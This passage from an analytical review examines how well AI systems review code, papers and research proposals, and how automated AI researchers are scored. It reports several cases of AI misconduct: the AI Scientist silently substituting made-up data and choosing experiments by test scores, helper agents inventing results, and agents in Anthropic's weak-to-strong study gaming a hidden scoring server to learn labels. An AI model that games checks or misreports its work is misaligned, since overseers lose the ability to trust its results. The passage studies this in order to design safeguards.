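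Using both reviewers would have added less than their separate results suggest. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches and Opus at medium effort rejected 29, but 22 of the patches were the same, so together they would have stopped 34. Two independent reviewers with the same rejection rates would have stopped about 42. The correlation between the two models' errors on the wrong patches is about 0.57, so together they are worth about 1.3 independent judges.

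Many of the apparent missed bugs in this study may be disagreements about what the request required. The labels relied mostly on strengthened tests derived from Django's official fix. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, a Claude model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour that the patch lacked. Without those patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically significant for any of the models. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the relevant defect and passed the patch anyway. These reviewers needed to know whether the defect mattered to the person who had asked for the fix.

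Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool uses such reviews. They concluded that no setting is a strong safeguard, which does not serve the company's interest, and they published their data.

### When only new information helps

The reviewer's task differed between the contest problems and the BOBA requests, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict on whether models can review code. A contest problem defines the correct output for every input, so a strong model can ignore a bad draft and solve the problem again. A request to change an existing project rarely specifies every detail, so a reviewer that solves it again may only repeat the writer's interpretation.

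A second model is most useful when it is clearly better than the writer at the task, or when the writer submitted its work with little checking. It can also help when the faults are visible in the work itself. In Song's experiment, the models from other companies all scored higher than Claude on the tutorials, where a reader can spot a contradiction or a false statement without knowing what the author was asked to write. On the programs, a fresh review by Claude scored highest. When a weaker model reviews a stronger one's work, having it list possible faults for the writer to consider is safer than letting it rewrite the work.

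Rereading cannot answer a question if the answer is in neither the request nor the code. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a small piece of outside information helped. Their models worked through projects of 20 requests each, in which later changes built on earlier ones. Without feedback, the models finished an average of 51% of projects with every test passing. The average rose to 59% when the researchers told a model after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let it try one repair. Starting again without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message rather than from a fresh attempt.

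More specific information worked better than repetition. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message through eight rounds of repair raised the share of failures fixed from about 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failed tests once worked as well as about three rounds of the bare message. However, the share of projects in which a model's repairs broke something that had worked also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

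The outside check still helped when the researchers also rejected one correct change in ten at random, and the models finished at most 2 percentage points fewer projects. Most of the gain disappeared when they rejected half of the correct changes. The three strict reviewers wrongly rejected about half too, and unlike the hidden tests, they also accepted 40 to 55% of the wrong changes.

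## AI systems that write research and review it

Some AI systems now write research papers and also score them, even though whole papers have no equivalent of the hidden tests that can often settle whether code works. The best known is the AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It does machine learning research, where a computer can run nearly all the experiments.

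### From idea to manuscript

The user names a research area, and the system then goes through four stages:

1. *Idea.* A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. One version of the system also has the model score its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
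2. *Experiment.* The system writes code, runs it and tries to fix any errors. In the more open-ended version, it tries many variants of an experiment at once, and a model picks the most promising one to develop further.
3. *Manuscript.* The system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for earlier work to cite.
4. *Review.* A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper.

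Models therefore judge the work long before the final review. The open-ended version divides the work among several models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o checks the figures and helps choose which experiments to extend, and o4-mini does the reviewing. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### The Automated Reviewer

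The Automated Reviewer gives o4-mini the manuscript and the NeurIPS reviewer instructions. The model writes five separate reviews, then acts as area chair and combines them into one decision.

Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, which it could not have seen. Their human baseline was the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. Their main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%.

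| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Decisions that matched | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, and its balanced accuracy supports this. But the human committees erred by being strict, while the Automated Reviewer errs by being lenient and approved about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. On the older papers, rejecting every submission would have matched the conference's decisions just as often (65%).

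Suppose a conference would accept 32 of 100 papers, as ICLR did in 2025. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would approve about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. Only 43% of the papers it approved would be ones the conference would accept, compared with 57% for a human committee with the NeurIPS error rates. Its rejections would be more reliable, since the conference would accept only about 14% of the papers the reviewer rejected. A stricter cut-off might correct the leniency, but it would also reject more good papers.

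The comparison is rough, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the human figures come from a different conference with different papers. They also tested the reviewer on papers by people and then used it to score papers by the AI Scientist. By its scores, newer models write better papers, and so does a system that runs more experiments. Both trends are plausible, but they depend on the scores one language model gave to text that other language models wrote, and such models can give familiar writing higher scores.

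### Three manuscripts at a workshop

For an outside test, Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes reports of ideas that failed. Workshops are smaller than the main conference and easier to get into. This one accepted 70% of submissions, while the conference accepted 32%. The workshop's organisers and the conference's leaders had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones, and could decline to review any that might be AI-generated.

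One of the three manuscripts scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with every AI-generated submission. The withdrawn paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme.

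The researchers kept the most promising outputs at each stage, then chose three manuscripts to submit because they fitted the theme, were correctly formatted, and came with code that ran and did what the idea required. They didn't edit the papers. They argue that without this filtering the system would still have written the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good argument that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often, because the one-in-three success rate covers only papers that people had already selected. The researchers also had to read the code to make their choice, which the Automated Reviewer can't do because it sees only the manuscript.

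If the workshop accepts 70% of submissions and its decisions are independent, there is a 97% chance that it will accept at least one of three ordinary submissions. So the result shows only that the system can produce a paper that reviewers find about as good as ordinary workshop papers, not that the paper's finding is correct or important. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Their judgment is easier to believe because it goes against their interest, since several of them work for or advise Sakana AI, which helped design the system.

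### A tournament of hypotheses

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, mainly in biomedicine so far. It consists of several *agents*, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps and can use tools such as web search. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses, a Reflection agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a Ranking agent runs a tournament that compares them in pairs. An Evolution agent then combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses to make new ones, which enter the same tournament.

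The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, and the winner of each match takes points from the loser. In the standard formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps.

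If K is 32 and a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400, the new hypothesis has an expected score of about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, so the ratings become 1224 and 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

The Ranking agent picks the winner, so the rating summarises that agent's choices, and a persuasive but false hypothesis can rank first. All the agents run on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Another agent summarises the recurring criticisms and the patterns in the debates, and the system adds this summary to the instructions for the next round, so the proposer gradually learns what the evaluator ranks highly.

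Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against known answers. On GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the ratings are informative, though ranking answers to exam questions may be easier than ranking untested hypotheses.

Their claims about the system rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

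| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses improve as the system runs longer (203 research goals) | Internal rating |
| The system outperforms other models and experts' best guesses (15 goals) | Internal rating |
| The system improves on experts' best guesses | Internal rating |
| Some existing drugs could treat a form of leukaemia | Tests on cancer cells |
| New targets for treating liver fibrosis | Tests on lab-grown liver tissue |
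| How a type of mobile DNA reaches many species of bacteria | Agreement with unpublished experiments |

Gottweis and colleagues warn that the rating may reward features that scientists don't value. The comparison with experts is especially weak, because Gemini judged its own elaborate proposals against a person's best guess. The researchers also ran a small evaluation with specialists, but the laboratory results are the strongest evidence.

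Whether a drug stops cancer cells from growing doesn't depend on how Gemini evaluates it. But scientists helped choose which proposals to test, so the successes don't show how good the average proposal was. Also, many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

In the bacterial case, researchers gave the system a question they had already answered in unpublished work, so it couldn't have found their result in a paper. It proposed the same explanation, that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses. But the researchers knew the answer when they chose the question, and choosing a good question is a large part of a discovery.

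### What the finished paper leaves out

A reviewer who sees only a finished paper doesn't know which experiments the writer ran and discarded. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two similar systems made such choices: the open-ended AI Scientist, with a different model writing the code, and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have encountered it before.

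Machine learning researchers usually train their methods on one part of the data, choose between them on a second part (the *validation* set), and hold out a third part for testing.

Luo and colleagues had each system choose among five experiments from each of 20 projects. At first, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that this experiment had the worst one, and had each system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made much the same choices both times.

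The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. It never chose the worst one before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory shifted less, with its choice of the best experiment falling from 78.5% to 43.5% and its choice of the worst rising from 1% to 10%. Scores in real projects rarely conflict this sharply, but both systems clearly used the test results when they chose.

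This produces the selection effect. Suppose a system tries 30 methods that each classify 70% of cases correctly, and scores each on 1,000 test examples. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 30 will score about 73% on average. The paper will then present only that method, and readers will have no way to tell that the system tried 29 others.

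In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no sound method could score much above 80% or 70%. Four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported scores of 97% or more. The system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers did not always mention the replacement.

Luo and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from seeing the whole research process. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. A Gemini model was right 51.4% of the time when it read only the paper, barely better than chance, and 74.0% when it also had the code and the logs, which record each step of the work. For results chosen after the fact, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%.

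With the full record, the model caught 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten of every 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about eight of those and 27 of the others, so a person would still need to check. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand and tested no human auditors, so the exact figures may not carry over to real submissions. The full record helps because even an excellent reviewer can't find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

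### Two rejections by the original authors

Another way to give the evaluator more knowledge is to choose someone who has already worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. They then asked the original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

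One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

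David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose". The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of these traits, then measured the traits mostly by counting such words. A high count might therefore show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent's method also did no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

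Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, found that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "proof by example". The alarm the agent recommended instead was very close to published methods, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

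The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost all the technical problems themselves. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000.

A separate agent that saw only the finished manuscript reviewed the writing agents' drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed the serious ones with minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject". The writing agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both writing agents cited its verdict in their final reports.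 Separating the reviewer from the writer achieved little here because the writer could decide which reviews to take seriously.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the rejections don't prove the AI reviewer was accurate. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

However, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught it each time.

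Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They judged that it too had run weak experiments and contributed nothing new. Its one improvement on the first agent was to use data that had changed in the real world.

Two rejections are still weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. An agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail twice in a row about half the time. The questions also required a new idea, and agents may do better on research that extends existing work step by step.

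The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews, so other experts can judge the objections. A fairer test would have other researchers attempt the same question and would not tell the reviewers which papers came from an agent.

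## Models judging research proposals before any experiment is run

Reviewing a finished paper cannot save the cost of its experiments. A language model can propose thousands of ideas in a day, while a laboratory may have the money to test ten, so someone has to reject most of them before they are tested. Some developers use a model for this too.

Judging a proposal means judging both the experiment's design and the idea behind it. A careful reader can often tell from the plan whether the experiment would be a fair test of the hypothesis. It is much harder to tell whether the hypothesis is right, or the new method any good, before anyone has tried it.

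### Sound and unsound plans

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the easier question in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 proposals for machine learning research. They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. The researchers kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed, and labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2. Dropping the papers in between left 641 sound and 458 unsound.

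Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal, keeping the paper's wording where possible and leaving out the results. To check the proposals, the researchers had models split each one into single claims and look for each claim in the original paper. The researchers discarded a proposal if the paper supported fewer than 70% of its claims.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each proposal's hypothesis and planned experiments and rated its rigour as high or low. Newer models have since replaced most of the twelve. Each model judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a step-by-step justification and a verdict. The strict prompt also told the model to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear.

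Under the standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under the strict prompt, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are sound. At these average rates, the two prompts would give the following results.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
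|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 776 | 232 |
| Share of approved proposals that are sound | 24% | 31% |
| Sound proposals lost | 16 | 128 |

If proposals were picked at random, 20% would be sound, so the standard prompt barely filters them. The strict prompt does a little better, but it rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

The strict prompt made the models harsher but no more accurate. Their balanced accuracy was 59% under the standard prompt and 58% under the strict one, while random guessing would give 50%.

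Models reacted very differently to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve at rejecting unsound proposals under the standard prompt (65%), but under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal, sound or not. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones. At those rates, it would approve about 355 proposals in the example, 37% of them sound. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

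### Leniency towards other people's ideas

Human researchers wrote these proposals, so self-preference cannot explain why the models approved so many bad ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sensibly advises developers to separate the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance. But separation doesn't fix lenient evaluation, and a separate model that approves three-quarters of unsound plans gives little protection.

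Ho and colleagues tested several other explanations for the leniency. A Qwen model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions was just as lenient as the finished version, which counts against the explanation that developers train models to be agreeable. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters approved 81% of the unsound proposals and one with 2 billion approved 69%, so small model size was not the cause either. The models also didn't seem to be remembering famous papers, because they were about as lenient towards papers from 2026, which were too recent for the models in that test to have seen in training.

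The models do take the content of the plans into account. When the researchers took 100 sound proposals and swapped the datasets and measures for ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with ordinary flaws. One unsound proposal involved training a speech system on both sound and video but running it on only one of them, with the claim that this would save computing power. GPT-5.4 noted that the plan didn't measure computing cost but approved it anyway. The Claude models that reviewed Django patches did something similar when they described a defect but still passed the patch. A model reviewing work like this may need more help deciding which faults matter than finding them.

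Letting the evaluator search the literature helped little. *SCHOLAREVAL* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that picks out each method in a proposal, looks for papers that used something similar, and reports whether it worked. Ho and colleagues turned its soundness scores into verdicts by setting a cut-off. At 7 out of 10, the system approved 97% of the unsound proposals. At 8, it approved 66% of the unsound proposals and 73% of the sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 54%. The strict prompt reached 58% on the same proposals without any searching.

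Moussa's team designed the system mainly to give detailed feedback, though, and it did better at that. On 117 ideas from four sciences, it raised more of the points human reviewers had made than an OpenAI research agent did. A researcher might reasonably use it to collect objections and then decide for herself.

### What the labels measure

The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. If they lowered a soundness score because of disappointing results or careless execution, a model that approved the original plan would be marked wrong when it may have been right.

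The reviewers' labels could reflect what they had learned from the results, so Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, and 65.3% of those that the reviewers had labeled unsound among the same 327. The models' leniency therefore doesn't depend on the reviewers' knowledge of the results.

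Experts who read the same text as the models judged the proposals more accurately. The published percentages imply that the experts rejected 191 of the 208 proposals labelled unsound and approved 69 of the 119 labelled sound, a balanced accuracy of 75%. Most of their mistakes were therefore rejections of sound proposals. On the same proposals, the best model under either prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%, and the models averaged 59% under the standard prompt. The comparison is approximate, because an expert could have recognised a paper, and a different set of experts might have reached different verdicts.

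### The same ideas before and after the experiments

A sound plan can still test an idea that doesn't work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well reviewers foresee such failures by having researchers carry out ideas that other experts had scored.

The ideas came from the same team's 2024 study, which compared proposals by 49 researchers with proposals by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated the system's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

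For the follow-up, 43 researchers each chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them. Experts had proposed 19 of the ideas and the model had proposed 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether an expert or the model had proposed each idea. The table shows the average scores out of ten before and after the experiments.

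| | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the experts' ideas on all four scores. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

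Random errors by the first reviewers would mostly have cancelled out over 24 ideas, so either those reviewers consistently overrated the model's ideas, or the researchers who carried them out did a worse job on them than on the experts' ideas. The second explanation has some support, because the researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each model idea and 113 on each expert idea. In six projects, they also replaced the human evaluation the model had proposed with an automatic one. But the second group of reviewers rated the code equally good for both kinds of idea, and leaving out the six projects didn't change the conclusions.

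The reviewers' comments suggest that they overrated ideas before the experiments were run. They often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote of a model's idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

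The selection effect may have contributed. The system had picked the model's ideas from thousands of candidates based only on its own judgment of their quality. If human reviewers are impressed by the same things, they will overrate the selected ideas too. The study didn't test this explanation.

The reviewers who scored the ideas before the experiments had not proposed them and did not know who had. Their scores still barely predicted the scores after the experiments, and the model's ideas that were first rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterward. The study is weaker evidence about today's models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and all the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models.

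### Scientists' tastes and models' tastes

Without results, an evaluator has to rely on taste. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists' tastes. They contacted the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part. Language models had proposed hypotheses about the question each preprint addressed, without seeing the scientists' own hypotheses. Each scientist then rated up to five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt.

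Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered them less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This may be favouritism, but the scientists had usually just studied the question, so they also had good reason to believe hypotheses close to theirs. In the medical school's experiment on grant proposals, by contrast, reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Those proposals shared a subject with the reviewer's papers but didn't necessarily agree with them.

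Models given the same scoring guide predicted these ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues tested three models, one of which could search the literature. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The models scored nearly every idea slightly above the middle of the scale, which is of little use for choosing among ideas.

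Training helped a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, predict how scientists rate hypotheses. Bao's team trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs in biology, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, more feasible 62% and more likely to be true 67%. Existing models built to predict human preferences did about as well as guessing. But the study by Si and colleagues gives reason to doubt that scientists' opinions of ideas predict results.

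### The effect of wording

A model that judges an idea from its description may reward the writing as well as the idea. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 600 ideas from published papers in 15 ways. Some versions were meant to change only the style, such as by making the text longer, grander or more confident. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. Six publicly downloadable models then scored every version.

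When the researchers compared rankings of the 600 ideas in plain and altered styles, about 5% of the top five and about 16% of the top 30 (roughly five ideas) had changed. That is enough to change which experiments a laboratory runs. Some of the changes may have been justified, because human checkers judged that around 7% of a sample of style rewrites had altered the scientific content.

The judges' weakness on substance is more worrying. When one version of an idea had clearly better content than another, the four general-purpose judges gave it a higher score only 50% of the time on average. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't quite the same as guessing. With no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the better version in 86% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%. Most of the judges were small, so the largest current models may do better.

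Asking the judges to allow for style did not make their scores less sensitive to it. Ji and colleagues then trained an extra model to describe each text's style to the judge, which raised the share of better versions the judge recognised from 50% to 76%. The average effect of style on the scores fell only from 0.57 points to 0.50, so a system that repeatedly rewrites a proposal to get a higher score could still succeed without improving the idea.

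### Predicting which idea will work

There is also evidence that models can learn to predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on several standard tests. They hid the results and asked models which method had won on more of them. Their system combined GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 such pairs, with a tool that searched for papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after that date, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right on only 52% of pairs even with the search tool, and other leading models of the period were not much better.

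Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from research on language models. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). They call this a large margin, but a difference of seven pairs could be chance. The result on the larger set of pairs is much firmer evidence that the system can predict results. The experts' near-random performance fits the finding that reviewers' scores given before an experiment are poor predictors of its outcome.

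Wen's team tested the system on unpublished projects from the follow-up by Si and colleagues, pairing each new idea with the existing method it was supposed to beat. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

The results for the published pairs come from authors testing their own new methods, which they want to win. The system might therefore have learned to spot which method a paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still rely on some irrelevant clue.

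These results can be reconciled with the failures on soundness. Models without special training did badly in both studies. Wen's system had thousands of past results to learn from, which neither the soundness judges nor the human reviewers had received in that form. It also chose between two ideas instead of passing or failing one, so general leniency didn't affect its choices, just as an author's general optimism doesn't affect how she ranks her own papers. And it answered a narrower question, since it could correctly predict the winner of a badly designed comparison that a judge of soundness should reject.

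*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar success, in which small models trained for the task matched or beat much larger models without that training. It also states that how much they would help in shortlisting ideas has not yet been shown. Shortlisting is a harder test than judging pairs because picking the ideas with the best forecasts out of thousands introduces the selection effect. A laboratory can use the forecasts to decide which experiments to run first, but it should expect the top-ranked ideas to do worse than predicted.

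## Automated researchers scored by a separate program

When an experiment takes an hour and costs a few dollars, an idea can be tested without first forecasting whether it will work. An AI agent can propose a method, try it, and send the result to a separate program that computes a score. That score doesn't depend on how well the agent writes or how promising the idea sounds. But an agent that sees many scores can learn to raise them without improving its methods, so it matters how much the program reveals. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 made different choices about this.

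### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at a task, and they will then make mistakes when judging the systems' answers. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, weak model label examples and training a stronger model on the flawed labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train the strong model on such labels. Both the weak and strong models had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

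The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model, the teacher is the weak one, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75.

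Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in about 112. The agents also started with the authors' code for the published methods.

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and kept them on a remote server. An agent sent in its predictions, and the server returned a PGR. The agents otherwise chose their own ideas and experiments, and shared their findings on a forum.

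This arrangement preserved ideas that a human screener might have rejected. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions the authors had expected to fail. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Both observations are informal, but they fit the evidence that people and models judge untested proposals badly.

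### How a hidden test wears out

The server accepted unlimited submissions, and every score it returned gave some information about the answers. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others used the scores to learn some of the hidden labels, or found patterns in the data that revealed the answer without the teacher. None of the authors had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

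Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and exploited the scoring in the same ways.

Even an honest agent used the test scores to decide what to try next, so the selection effect inflates the 0.97 somewhat. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 0.97 and 0.23, which in the example above would be about 15 percentage points of accuracy, far more than luck should produce on a test of reasonable size. A more serious possibility is that the methods suited one dataset and would fail on others.

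Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging maths solutions and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double what people's methods had scored. The other scored 0.75 on maths, but on code it made the student worse than its teacher.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method relies on the model's own preferences, and they suspect they extracted these poorly because they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

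Accounts of this trial differ on which method failed. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's advantage disappeared in production. But the technical report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78. The trial gives reason to doubt that gains on small models carry over to large ones, but it does not show how the best method would have done.

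### The August safeguards

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider task and much tighter scoring in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

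Each behaviour had three to five *benchmarks*, or standard tests, that counted towards the score. For each benchmark, a program computed what share of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares and takes the nth root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering only the easy tests.

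Every method went through the same steps:

1. *Frozen description.* Before training, the agent wrote a short paper that explained the method and the reasons for it, without results. The system locked this text and published it unchanged beside the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew the score.
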